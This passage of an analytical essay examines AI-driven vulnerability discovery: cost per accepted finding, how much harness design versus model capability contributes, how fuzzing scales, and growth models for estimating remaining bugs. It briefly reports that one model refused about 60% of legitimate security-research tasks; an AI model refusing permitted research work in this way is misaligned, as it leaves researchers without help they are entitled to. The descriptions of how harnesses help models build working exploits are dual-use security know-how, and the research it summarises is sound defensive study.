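With N candidate reports, of which a fraction π are genuine, the cost per accepted finding is:

(G + V + R + T) / (N × π)

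Checking the reports costs N × h × w, where h is the hours per report and w is the hourly wage. Dividing by the N × π accepted findings gives a cost of h × w / π per finding. At one hour per report and $150 an hour, each accepted finding costs $750 to check if 20% of the reports are genuine and $167 if 90% are.

Suppose two models are equally good at finding bugs, and each needs $500 of computing per genuine bug. If we leave out R and T, which are the same for both, the model whose reports are 20% genuine costs $1,250 per finding, and the one whose reports are 90% genuine costs $667. A budget of $100,000 pays for 80 findings with the first model and 150 with the second. The second model's count is nearly double, although it finds genuine bugs no faster.

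This gain disappears if the searcher doesn't pay for the checking. A company that sends raw reports to an open-source project leaves the checking to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. The company's cost per finding then looks low because it excludes the maintainers' time.

Checking the reports can cost more than the computing. Anthropic didn't publish the cost of its Firefox search, so Pesoli and colleagues assumed the model and harness cost $5,000 to $20,000, or $227 to $909 for each of the 22 vulnerabilities. If an expert needed half an hour to two hours to check each of the 112 reports, at $100 to $250 an hour, that would add $255 to $2,545 per vulnerability. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a low bill for the model doesn't imply a low cost per vulnerability.

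### Few published costs are comparable

Anthropic reported that a thousand runs of Mythos Preview on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. That total is widely repeated as the cost of a single "$20,000 bug". Pesoli and colleagues take "several dozen" to mean 24 to 48, which gives an upper limit of $417 to $833 per finding. The run that found the showcased bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Anthropic's account doesn't give the share of findings that proved genuine, so the cost per accepted finding could be higher.

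In November 2026, OpenAI searched the Linux kernel for flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, one run validated 948 such flaws and generated patches for them, and the model use cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per vulnerability and adds that the unreleased model also built working exploits.

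The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's price includes an exploit and a patch, and OpenAI was looking for one serious kind of flaw in a different operating system. The 1.5- to 3-fold difference between them therefore doesn't show that finding a bug became more expensive within a few months.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defense research agency DARPA, provides the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison between 2025 and 2026. Its 2025 contestants built systems that found and patched vulnerabilities, some of which the organizers had planted in open-source projects. Lbath and colleagues cite a June 2026 report by the security company RunSybil about reproducing top results from the competition with generally available models and $600. Comparing that sum with what the original teams spent on the same targets would keep the task fixed, but it could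 exaggerate the fall in cost because the targets and many of the answers were public by 2026.

At OpenAI's price of $1,280 each, $100 million would pay for about 78,000 vulnerabilities, which is more than the increase of about 50,000 in CVE records between the two ten-month periods. The Glasswing partners may not have used all their credits, and nobody could keep finding kernel flaws at a constant price. Still, the budget was large enough to have a visible effect on the public records.

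### What a report should disclose

Pesoli and colleagues list 16 things that reports on AI bug searches should disclose. Companies can give totals for a whole campaign, so they don't have to reveal exploits or private prompts.

| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Reports | Raw candidates; candidates after merging duplicates; reports submitted; reports accepted; number reviewed per accepted report |
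| Quality | Severity; whether an attack is credible; supporting evidence, such as inputs that reproduce the bug; status of patches and tests |
| People's work | Hours of validation; hours of impact assessment; hours of maintainers' review; engineering effort on the harness |
| Search effort | Number of runs and cost of failed ones; time to the first useful finding; spending on computing, model access and tools |

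Readers can't calculate the cost per accepted finding from Anthropic's accounts of its Firefox and OpenBSD searches. For Firefox, Anthropic gave the number of reports submitted and accepted, but not the number of runs or the cost. For OpenBSD, it gave the number of runs and an upper limit on the cost, but not the number of accepted reports.

The list also omits how thoroughly other people had already searched the program. Two companies could fill in all 16 items and report very different costs because one of them searched a program after others had found its easy bugs.

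### Deeper or wider?

The effect of extra money on the count depends on where people spend it. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of searching the same programs harder by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They found that getting the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but getting each additional bug within a fixed time requires multiplying the number of machines.

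If finding each new bug requires doubling the number of machines, five more bugs require 32 times as many machines, and ten more require 1,024 times as many. In a set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, the number of extra vulnerabilities found rose by almost the same amount each time the number of machines doubled.

Böhme and Falk simulated thousands of machines by dividing the times in their logs, so that a bug found after eight minutes counted as found after one minute with eight machines. This assumes that the machines share everything they learn without any overhead, so finding additional bugs should take even more machines in practice.

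They also imagine that Google runs its fuzzers on 25,000 machines until it stops finding new bugs. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with the same fuzzers and twice as many machines as that would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical bug in a month. An attacker with 250 million machines, 100 times as many as Google, would find at most five more.

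Other research on fuzzing has found similar results. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites a seven-day experiment in which the amount of code reached grew roughly with the logarithm of time, and an earlier study in which the number of bugs rose in proportion to the code reached.

The formula for the expected count produces the same pattern if detection rates vary widely. Suppose a program has 100 bugs, 20 each with detection rates of 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 per run. One run should find about 15 bugs, 10 runs about 35, 100 runs about 55 and 1,000 runs about 75. Every tenfold increase in runs adds about 20 bugs, so each additional 20 takes ten times as many runs as the 20 before.

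Now suppose that there are many such programs, all unsearched, and enough money for 1,000 runs.

| How to spend 1,000 runs | Runs per program | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 program | 1,000 | 75 |
| 10 programs | 100 | about 550 |
| 100 programs | 10 | about 3,500 |
| 1,000 programs | 1 | about 14,800 |

The same model with the same budget finds about 200 times as many bugs in the last row as in the first. Doubling the budget for the single program adds about six bugs, while doubling it by searching another 1,000 programs doubles the count.

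Wide searches have limits too, because someone has to set up each program so that the model can build and test it, and only so many programs have bugs that anyone cares about. They also leave most of the hard bugs in place, so a determined attacker who studies one program may still succeed.

*The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a 2020 paper, reports evidence that a breadth-first approach also made teams of human bug hunters more effective. Using different searchers may help too. Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues from a mathematical model that twelve different fuzzers running for a month should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year. If the same is true of AI systems, thousands of newcomers with different models and harnesses should find more bugs than one company that spends the same amount on a single system.

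Much of the searching in 2026 was spread across many code bases. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that by June, OpenAI's Codex Security had scanned more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 code bases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the reported issues as fixed, a large total that averages only between two and three per code base.

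The total number of CVE records is therefore especially sensitive to spending, because it covers thousands of programs, many of which nobody had searched with AI before. In a heavily fuzzed program, a large rise is harder to explain by effort alone if the new searchers use the same methods as the old ones. Böhme and Falk's results apply to fuzzers, though, and a language model that learns about a program during a long run may gain more from extra searching. GPT-6 Sol's late discoveries in Windows are an example.

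### When the same money buys more searching

A constant budget buys more searching over time because models get cheaper. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

If the price of bug finding fell as fast, a budget that paid for 10 runs last year would pay for 130 runs of equal quality today. On an untouched copy of the program with 100 bugs, the expected count would rise from 35 to 57. If the searcher instead spread the extra runs over 12 more programs of the same kind, the count would rise to about 450. Neither increase would require the best model to improve, because a cheaper model could do what only an expensive one could do before.

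Whether the rise counts as AI progress depends on how we measure effort. The searcher's effort was 13 times as large in runs but unchanged in dollars, and the detection rate per dollar rose 13-fold. A claim about "the same effort" is therefore unclear without a unit.

The 13-fold figure may be too high for bug finding, which wasn't among the five benchmarks. Lbath and colleagues assume that the cost per validated finding will eventually fall 4.7-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for a level of performance two years after a model first reaches it. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted AI prices fell by only about half in a year. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens, which outweighed the lower price per token. A company that keeps switching to the newest model may therefore get fewer extra searches for its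 money than one satisfied with last year's level of performance.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate from November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If bug hunting kept a constant share of that capacity, AI searching also grew 4.6-fold, twice as fast as the number of CVE records. If the number of bugs found rose nearly in proportion to the amount of searching, the extra searching could account for the whole rise in records, even if each run got no better at finding bugs. But nobody knows what share of the capacity went to bug hunting, and people found some of the vulnerabilities without AI. If most of the extra runs went into programs that others had already searched thoroughly, even 4.6 times as much searching would explain only a small part of the rise.

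## How much of the credit belongs to the harness?

The two Firefox totals can't show how much of the increase came from Mozilla's harness. Several experiments in 2026 kept the model fixed and changed only the harness, so they give a better idea of how much a harness can add.

### What each step contributes

A bug-finding harness usually chooses where to look, supplies context, runs tests to confirm suspected bugs, merges duplicates and filters out false reports. Some of these steps mainly help the system find more bugs, while others mainly make its reports more reliable.

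| Step | Real bugs found | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing files or functions | More, if the choice is good | Little effect |
| Supplying context | More or fewer | Higher or lower |
| Running tests | More, if the model learns from failed attempts | Higher |
| Merging duplicates | No effect on distinct bugs | Little effect |
| Filtering reports | Slightly fewer | Higher |

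*Revelio* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that separates searching from testing. A cheap model reads every source file and lists suspected memory errors. The harness merges duplicates and ranks the list, and a stronger model tries to write an input that triggers each of the top-ranked errors. The harness reports a bug only if a sanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors in a running program, confirms it in a fresh run.

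In a trial on ten projects, Revelio found 10 bugs when the model had one attempt at each input and 17 when it had five. Testing therefore probably raised the number found as well as the share that was correct. With ten attempts it found only 13. Extra attempts shouldn't make a search find less, so the drop is probably chance, and differences of a few bugs in this trial mean little.

A filter can't find anything new, and it usually discards some real bugs. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had models re-read their own reports and drop the ones that seemed false. Later review showed that 680 of the 1,232 rejected reports were correct. Some of these described problems that also appeared in reports the model kept, but the filter still lost about 10% of the real problems. GPT-5.6 Sol lost about 2%, and one version of DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 23%.

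Requiring a working test is a stricter filter. According to the research digest *Daily Scholar Papers Report* (2026), AnyPoC, a harness that turns bug reports into tests, produced 1.3 times as many valid tests for real bugs as general coding agents did and rejected 9.8 times as many false reports. It therefore mainly improved reliability.

### Experiments that keep the model fixed

Galea Curmi and Wilde also compared harness settings across four models. They searched about 150 files of a real gateway program that passes requests to language models. Its vulnerabilities weren't public at the time. The minimal prompt is just a request to find security vulnerabilities. The engineered prompt adds a list of vulnerability types, tricks attackers typically use and advice on avoiding false alarms. A third setting adds a code map, made with the analysis tool CodeQL, that shows which functions call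 each other and where outside input enters. The table gives the average number of confirmed vulnerabilities over two runs.

| Model | Minimal prompt | Engineered prompt | Engineered prompt and code map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 86.5 | 80 |
| Composer-2.5 | 72.5 | 91.5 | 87 |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.5 | 71.5 | 42 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13 | 21 | 25.5 |

Galea Curmi and Wilde emphasize the change from the first column to the last. The count rose by 96% for Gemma, the smallest model, by 38% for GLM, by 20% for Composer and not at all for GPT-5.5. But the middle column shows that the prompt produced most of the gains. Adding the code map to the prompt lowered the count for every model except Gemma.

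The results are also noisy. With the code map, GLM found 29 vulnerabilities in one run and 55 in the other. A code map made with a different tool did raise GPT-5.5's average to 91.

Part of the prompt's effect may come from longer searches. GLM's runs cost about $13 with the minimal prompt, $71 with the engineered prompt and $24 with the code map. The engineered prompt gave GLM 2.3 times as many findings, but at more than five times the cost. For GPT-5.5, the cost rose only from about $100 to $108.

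Hou and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same ten projects in four increasingly strict setups. It found 6 bugs with a bare prompt, 7 when the prompt described Revelio's two stages, 11 when the model also had to submit a structured list of suspected bugs, and 14 in the full harness, which enforced the stages. The share of false reports fell from 33% to zero. Based on the published cost per bug, the total cost was about $100 with the bare prompt and about $118 with the full harness, so extra spending can't explain most of the increase in bugs found.

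Their larger comparison is harder to interpret. On 100 projects, Revelio found 175 bugs, while Claude Code found 55 and Codex 39. Hou and colleagues call the costs similar, but they mean the cost per bug. In total, Revelio spent about $1,600, Claude Code $890 and Codex $350. Claude Code was also at a disadvantage because its model, Opus 4.7, refused about 60% of the tasks, so the researchers used Opus 4.6 for those.

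Instructions alone can greatly increase the number of vulnerabilities a model exploits. In *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-5.4 and its tools fixed and varied only whether it had a written audit procedure. AI agents had written the procedure by practicing on 813 past vulnerabilities and revising the text after failures. On 371 newer vulnerabilities, GPT-5.4 produced working exploits for 4 (1%) without the procedure and 23 (6%) with it.

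Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) went further in *Synthesizing Multi-Agent Harnesses for Vulnerability Discovery* and automated the design of the whole harness. Their program, AgentFlow, proposes a harness, runs it, looks for the causes of failures and proposes a better one. According to *Daily Scholar Papers Report*, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate rose from 35.2% to 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 long tasks in a computer terminal. The rate reached only 51.8% when AgentFlow couldn't change the prompts, and 76.4% when it couldn't change how the agents were connected.

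These were general computing tasks rather than bug searches. AgentFlow apparently used the same tasks to tune and score the harness, so the gain might be smaller on new tasks. In a separate search, AgentFlow found ten unknown flaws in the Chrome browser with the model Kimi K2.5. Those ten don't show how much AgentFlow added, because there is no count for Kimi K2.5 in a simpler harness.

### Do stronger models gain more?

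The strongest model gained the least in the code map experiment. Hou and colleagues found a different pattern when they tried several combinations of models and harnesses on their ten projects. Sorcar, like Claude Code, is a general coding agent.

| Model | Claude Code | Sorcar | Revelio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 6 | 14 |

Sonnet, the stronger model, found seven or eight more bugs with Revelio than with Sorcar or Claude Code, while Haiku found two more or none. The ratios don't consistently favor Sonnet. Revelio more than doubled Sonnet's count compared with Sorcar and left Haiku's unchanged, but compared with Claude Code it doubled Sonnet's count and tripled Haiku's, though only from one bug to three. Runs with Revelio also cost more than runs with the other two harnesses for both models.

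Haiku probably gained little from Revelio because the harness requires a working input for every bug, which Haiku could rarely produce. It succeeded for 9% of the suspected bugs it tested, compared with 50% for Sonnet.

Giving a model more tools can fail for the same reason. In one setting that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, the model could look up parts of the code map when it needed them. GPT-5.5 used this tool in every batch of files, while Gemma used it in only 3 of 32 batches per run. But GPT-5.5 found fewer vulnerabilities with the tool than when it received the same kind of map in advance, so using a tool doesn't guarantee a gain.

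Research on other tasks has also had mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a planning step raised the success rate of weaker models but slightly lowered that of stronger ones. Ready-made tools helped models that were bad at using a command line, while models that were good at it did better with the command line alone. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a benchmark, Harness-Bench, on which weaker models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), both the size and the direction of the effect varied between model families.

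How much credit belongs to the harness therefore seems to depend on what it adds. Advice that a strong model doesn't need mostly helps weaker ones. The ability to run experiments and build proofs can help stronger models more, because they use it better.

### Why two counts can't divide the credit

Suppose researchers test an old and a new model, each in both an old and a new harness. All four searches use the same effort on identical copies of one program.

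| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 20 bugs | 80 bugs |
| New model | 40 bugs | 270 bugs |

In this table, the new model finds twice as many bugs as the old one in the old harness and about 3.4 times as many in the new harness. The new harness multiplies the old model's count by 4 and the new model's by almost 7. The effect of changing the model therefore depends on the harness, and vice versa.

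The formula m × h × k for the ratio between the Firefox counts assumes that the model's factor, m, is the same in every harness. If that were true here, the new model in the new harness would find 20 × 2 × 4 = 160 bugs. The other 110 appear only because the new harness increases the new model's count by a larger factor than the old model's.

The model's share of the credit also depends on which change we count first. If the model changes first, the count rises from 20 to 40 and then to 270, so the model gets credit for 20 of the 250 extra bugs, or 8%. If the harness changes first, the count rises from 20 to 80 and then to 270, so the model gets credit for 190, or 76%. The average of the two is 42%, but averaging is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't measure how much the model improved.

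Field reports usually give only the counts for the old model in the old harness (20 here) and the new model in the new harness (270). The other two counts could take many values. If the old model found 200 bugs in the new harness and the new model found 25 in the old one, the new model would find at most 1.35 times as many bugs as the old model in the same harness. If those two counts were swapped, it would find at least 10 times as many.

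To learn more about the harness's contribution, someone has to run the old model in the new harness, or the new model in the old one. Mozilla calls swapping models "trivial" once a pipeline exists, and it did run Opus 4.6 in its new harness, but it hasn't published the results of a matched search.

### Should anyone subtract the harness?

Some researchers think the whole system is the right thing to measure. Lbath and colleagues rate systems by how much of a task they complete on real software without human help and how often their results are correct. They don't try to estimate what the model would achieve alone.

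A model can't search a program without some kind of harness, so removing the harness completely would leave no bug search to measure. Even the "minimal" setting in the experiment with four models used a harness to select files and filter reports. Attackers and defenders can also both use the best harness they have.

The boundary between model and harness is also becoming less clear. In AgentFlow, the same model that does the tasks also proposes changes to its harness. If a model can improve its own harness, the gain is arguably part of the model's capability. Training can blur the boundary too. *Finding the Right Fit* cites an experiment in which reinforcement learning improved one model's score by 0.6 points in its maker's harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. Perhaps the model had already learned to work in its maker's harness and had more to learn about Codex.

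I think both views are right about different questions.

In the invented table, the count of 270 bugs measures what AI can do to a program today, regardless of how much the harness contributes. The relevant ratios for how fast models are improving are 2 and 3.4, which compare the models in the same harness. The ratio of 270 to 20, or 13.5, measures how fast whole systems improved. It is a poor basis for predicting the effect of the next model, which may arrive without another large improvement in the harness.

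### Old models were often better than they looked

In the invented table, anyone who judged the old model by its 20 bugs underestimated it, since it could find 80 in a better harness. The same has happened with real models. GPT-5.4 produced almost six times as many exploits once it had a good audit procedure. On the ten projects in Hou and colleagues' trials, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 together found 17 bugs using Revelio, while the more capable Opus 4.7 found 8 using Claude Code.

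Revelio's results don't seem to depend on the models remembering bugs from training. Of ten vulnerabilities published after the models' release, Revelio found nine and Claude Code found seven. Revelio also found 19 previously unknown vulnerabilities in seven projects that had been fuzzed for five to eight years, for a total of about $300.

Lbath and colleagues likewise conclude that AI systems could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities without human help by October 2025, several months before Mythos Preview. So earlier models could probably have found some of the bugs discovered in 2026. But a harness built later may rely on lessons from newer models, so a good result with an old model doesn't mean anyone could have achieved it when the model came out.

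Today's models may be underestimated for the same reason. If a future harness raised the new model's count from 270 to 1,000 and the old model's only from 80 to 100, the new model would find 10 times as many bugs as the old one, rather than 3.4 times as many.

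## Can growth models estimate how many bugs are left?

When one system searches a program week after week, it usually finds fewer bugs each time. Since the early 1970s, engineers have used this slowdown to estimate how many bugs remain, using statistical tools called software reliability growth models. The "growth" is in the program's reliability, which increases as people fix its faults. As Littlewood and Sofer explain in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, most early growth models treat the program as a black box and use only the times between failures.

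Engineers developed these models for failures during testing and ordinary use. Security researchers later applied them to vulnerabilities by counting each discovery as a failure.

### Four growth models

Jelinski and Moranda published one of the first growth models in 1972. They assumed that a program starts with N bugs, that every bug has the same detection rate k, and that someone fixes each bug perfectly as soon as it appears. After i − 1 fixes, N − i + 1 bugs remain, so the discovery rate is:

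k(N − i + 1)

With 100 bugs and a k of 0.01 per day, searchers find one bug a day at first and one every two days after 50 fixes. Each fix lowers the discovery rate by the same amount, so a graph of the rate against the number of fixes is a straight line that reaches zero at N fixes.

In 1979, Goel and Okumoto turned the same idea into a curve for the expected number of bugs found by time t:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

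Here a is the number of bugs that searchers would eventually find, and b is the detection rate of each bug. The actual count varies randomly around the curve. Miller (1985) proved in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth* that we can't tell from a single record of discovery times whether this model or the Jelinski-Moranda model produced it.

Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, challenged the assumption that all bugs are equally easy to find. If they differ, the easy ones tend to appear first, and early fixes improve the program more than later ones. Littlewood's model lets the detection rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. The expected number found is then:

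m(t) = N(1 − (β/(β + t))^α)

The numbers α and β describe how the rates are spread out. When α is small, many bugs have rates close to zero, and discoveries continue long after the easy bugs have been found.

Musa and Okumoto (1984), in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement*, went a step further:

m(t) = (1/c) ln(1 + qct)

The initial discovery rate is q, and c determines how quickly the search slows down. If c is 0.01, each bug found lowers the discovery rate by about 1%. The rate never reaches zero and the curve never levels off, so this growth model has no finite total number of bugs. The curve resembles what Böhme and Falk saw with fuzzers, where each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines.

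Miller showed that all four models belong to one family. The family's general form is Σ(1 − e^(−rᵢt)), the formula for the expected count in unsearched code with time in place of effort. It gives the first two models if all the rates are equal, and Littlewood's if they follow a gamma distribution. The Musa-Okumoto model is the limit of Littlewood's as α approaches zero and N grows without bound, where nearly all the bugs are almost impossible to find.

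Researchers have since extended these models in two ways that are useful for AI searches. One replaces calendar time with the effort spent so far, W, so that the Goel-Okumoto curve becomes a(1 − e^(−bW)). The other lets the detection rate change at a known date, for example when a team gets a new tool. If the rate changes from b₁ to b₂ at time T, the expected number found by a later time t is:

a(1 − e^(−b₁T − b₂(t − T)))

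### An estimate of 130 for a program with 1,000 bugs

In the invented program with 100 easy bugs and 900 hard ones, two equal weeks of searching found 72 bugs and then 32. Under the Goel-Okumoto model, each week's count should be the same fraction of the one before. Here the fraction is 32/72, or 0.44, so b is 0.81 per week. The estimated total is:

a = 72 / (1 − 32/72) ≈ 130

The two searches found 104 bugs, so the growth model estimates that 26 are left. In fact 896 are left.

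The data and arithmetic were correct, but the Goel-Okumoto model assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find. The count fell steeply because the easy bugs were running out. The 900 hard bugs added only about nine discoveries a week, too few to affect the estimate much.

By the fourth week, the system has found 133 bugs, more than the growth model's estimate of the program's total. Refitting the curve to the first five weeks gives a total of about 152, nine more than the 143 found by then. The system finds about nine more in the sixth week alone.

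Littlewood and Sofer saw the same pattern when they fitted the Jelinski-Moranda model to real data. The estimated total was often only slightly larger than the number of bugs already found, and it rose as more bugs appeared. In one data set collected by John Musa of Bell Labs, every estimate from the 25th failure onwards implied that the program had no bugs left, but each time the program failed again. Other researchers had concluded that such estimates are reliable only near the end of debugging. Littlewood and Sofer point out that this is little help in practice, because nobody knows when debugging is nearly finished.

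Littlewood and Sofer explain the problem using the straight line in the Jelinski-Moranda model, which relates the discovery rate to the number of bugs already found. Early data lie at the left end of the line and show the initial discovery rate fairly well. The line reaches zero at the total number of bugs, far to the right, so a small error in the slope changes the estimated total a lot. Their version of the model estimates the initial rate instead of the total and treats both of its unknowns as uncertain. It gave better reliability predictions on all the data sets they compared. Growth models are thus more useful for predicting the next few discoveries than for estimating how many bugs remain.

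Measuring effort solves only part of the problem. Suppose that the team in our example searches only half as much in the second week and finds 19 bugs instead of 32. A Goel-Okumoto fit based on calendar time then gives a total of 98. A fit based on effort gives about 128, close to the original estimate of 130. The correction largely removes the error caused by searching less, but the estimate is still far below 1,000. curl's record would need the same correction for July 2026, when the project accepted no reports.

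Littlewood's model allows for hard bugs by letting detection rates differ, but it can also miss a large group of them. It has three unknowns, so it needs a third week of data. With weekly counts of 72, 32 and 17, it estimates a total of about 160 bugs. The model assumes that detection rates follow a smooth gamma distribution, and fitting that distribution to three weeks of counts can't reveal a separate group of 900 bugs that the system has barely begun to find.

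### Is the total finite at all?

The Musa-Okumoto curve can also match the counts of 72 and 32 exactly. The table compares the two fitted curves' predictions with what the system should find.

| | System finds | Goel-Okumoto predicts | Musa-Okumoto predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 17 | 14 | 21 |
| Week 4 | 12 | 6 | 15 |
| Week 5 | 10 | 3 | 12 |
| Total after 100 weeks | 669 | 130 | 330 |

After two weeks, one curve implies that 26 bugs are left and the other that the supply is endless, and we can't tell from the data which is right. The third week hardly helps, since the two predictions are off by about the same amount. By the fifth week, the curve that implies an endless supply is clearly better, although the program has a finite number of bugs. Over 100 weeks, both predictions are much too low.

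Miller found that this difficulty is general. With limited data, there is "no sharp demarcation" between growth models with a finite number of bugs and those with an infinite number. An infinite-bug model may even fit data generated by a finite-bug model better than the finite-bug model itself does.

*Applying Software Security Growth Model to Web Browser Software* fitted three growth models to the vulnerabilities in one version of Chromium. All three models have a finite total, but the estimates of that total were 225, 1,168 and 2,737. The two larger estimates came from models that fitted the data equally well, each with a goodness-of-fit score of 0.992.

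Repeating the search would help more than choosing a better curve. Miller describes experiments in which researchers debugged the same program 50 times from the same starting point. They could then estimate each bug's rate directly from how long it took to appear in each run, whereas a live project provides only one run. When the bugs were ranked from most to least frequent, their rates fell by a roughly constant factor from one bug to the next, which produces a curve close to Musa and Okumoto's.

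Some researchers argue from theory that the supply of vulnerabilities is endless. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) offers a specially constructed program as a formal proof that code can contain infinitely many. It also cites an argument by Spring and Illari, based on the limits of what computers can decide about programs, that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited. But a constructed example can't show how many vulnerabilities Firefox has, or how quickly a particular system would find them.

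### Rescorla finds no clear depletion

*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) is the best-known early attempt to measure depletion in security data. Rescorla wanted to know whether finding and publishing vulnerabilities made software measurably better. If searches barely reduce the supply of bugs, an attacker is unlikely to find the same bug as a defender, and publishing a bug the defender has found may do more harm than good.

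Rescorla used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a public index of vulnerabilities run by the US standards agency NIST. He selected programs with at least 20 entries, which left 1,678 vulnerabilities, and corrected obvious errors by hand. ICAT didn't record when a vulnerability entered the code, so he used the release date of the earliest version listed as affected.

He first counted the vulnerabilities found each quarter in four operating systems, starting from their release. He fitted a straight line and a Goel-Okumoto curve to each system's counts. The table gives the average lifetime of a vulnerability according to the fitted curve, and a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing a trend this strong if there were no real trend.

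| Program | Released | Vulnerabilities | Fitted lifetime | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | August 1996 | 111 | Fit failed | None |
| Solaris 2.5.1 | May 1996 | 106 | 12 years | 0.17 |
| FreeBSD 4.0 | March 2000 | 39 | 3 years | 0.29 |
| Red Hat Linux 7.0 | August 2000 | 51 | 2.4 years | 0.33 |

None of the trends was statistically significant. Rescorla also applied the Laplace test, which checks whether events bunch towards the start or end of a period more than they would at a constant rate. It showed a significant decline only at the very end of each series, where he considered the data unreliable.

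He then grouped vulnerabilities by the year they entered the code, from 1997 to 2000. Discoveries clearly declined only for the 1999 group. When he repeated the analysis with only severe vulnerabilities, he again found little sign of depletion.

Finally, Rescorla combined all 1,391 vulnerabilities he could date. The fitted Goel-Okumoto curve gave an average lifetime of 48.6 months and an estimated total of 1,521 vulnerabilities, only 9% more than people had already found. But he warned that this method exaggerates depletion, because many of the programs were only a few years old and couldn't yet contain old vulnerabilities.

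Rescorla concluded that he couldn't rule out a constant discovery rate, which is a weaker claim than that the rate was constant. The curves for FreeBSD and Red Hat suggest a fairly quick decline, with lifetimes of three years or less, but 39 or 51 vulnerabilities were too few to distinguish such a decline from chance.

He lists several other weaknesses. About 15% of the data points had no definite version in which the vulnerability first appeared. People may lose interest in an old program, which would look like depletion, or invent a new kind of attack, which would hide depletion. Above all, he had no measure of how hard people were searching except the number of vulnerabilities they found, which was the quantity he was trying to explain.

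### Ozment and Schechter find a decline in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) asked the same question about one operating system, using much better dates. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long prioritized security and its complete history was public. They reasoned that if discoveries didn't slow down there, discoveries probably wouldn't slow down in less careful projects either.

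"Milk or Wine: Does Software Security Improve with Age?" (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) combined OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases to list the vulnerabilities found between May 1998 and November 2005. It used older versions of the source code to determine when each vulnerability first appeared, and chose the earliest possible date when this was uncertain. The final list had 140 vulnerabilities across 15 releases.

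Of these vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in version 2.3, the first release in the study. Ozment and Schechter call them foundational. At least 61% of the code in the last release had stayed unchanged since version 2.3, so the old code's large share of the vulnerabilities doesn't mean it was worse than the new code.

New code can't add foundational vulnerabilities. People reported 58 of them in the first half of the study (95% confidence interval 43 to 73) and 28 in the second (18 to 38), and the intervals don't overlap. The Laplace test also showed a decline, statistically significant by the end of the sixth year.

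Ozment and Schechter then tried seven growth models. Only Musa's logarithmic model fitted the data and predicted each next discovery well enough to pass their tests. By this model's estimate, the discovery rate fell from 0.051 to 0.024 vulnerabilities a day, or from about one every 20 days to one every 42.

They also used it to estimate that people had found 67.6% of the foundational vulnerabilities, which would mean about 129 in total and 42 still hidden. However, the logarithmic curve has no finite total, so the percentage must depend on some further assumption. The decline in reports is much better supported than this estimate.

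Even with the decline, people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the foundational vulnerabilities. The flaw that Provos added in November 1998, six months after version 2.3, stayed in the code unreported for most of the study.

The study has other limits. Vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched, how long they spent or how skilled they were, so falling interest could explain some of the decline. When an outside supplier fixed several flaws in one update without giving details, Ozment and Schechter counted them as one. They acknowledge this could make depletion look faster than it was. Before the study began, OpenBSD's developers had also fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them, so the data start after an unknown amount of searching.

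Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the analysis to a longer period and a second program in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, which covered OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable with time, although today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code.

### Why the two studies disagree

Ozment and Schechter attribute much of the disagreement to the data. ICAT often omitted old versions from its lists of affected software, so a vulnerability could look much younger than it was. These omissions made Rescorla's dates less accurate, but they don't easily explain his result. He points out that such errors should make discoveries appear to decline faster with age, and he still found no clear decline.

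The length of the studies probably mattered more for two of Rescorla's four programs, FreeBSD and Red Hat, because his records for them covered only about three years. In OpenBSD, the Laplace test first showed evidence of a decline after four years, and the result became significant after six. If Ozment and Schechter had stopped after three years, they might have reached the same conclusion as Rescorla.

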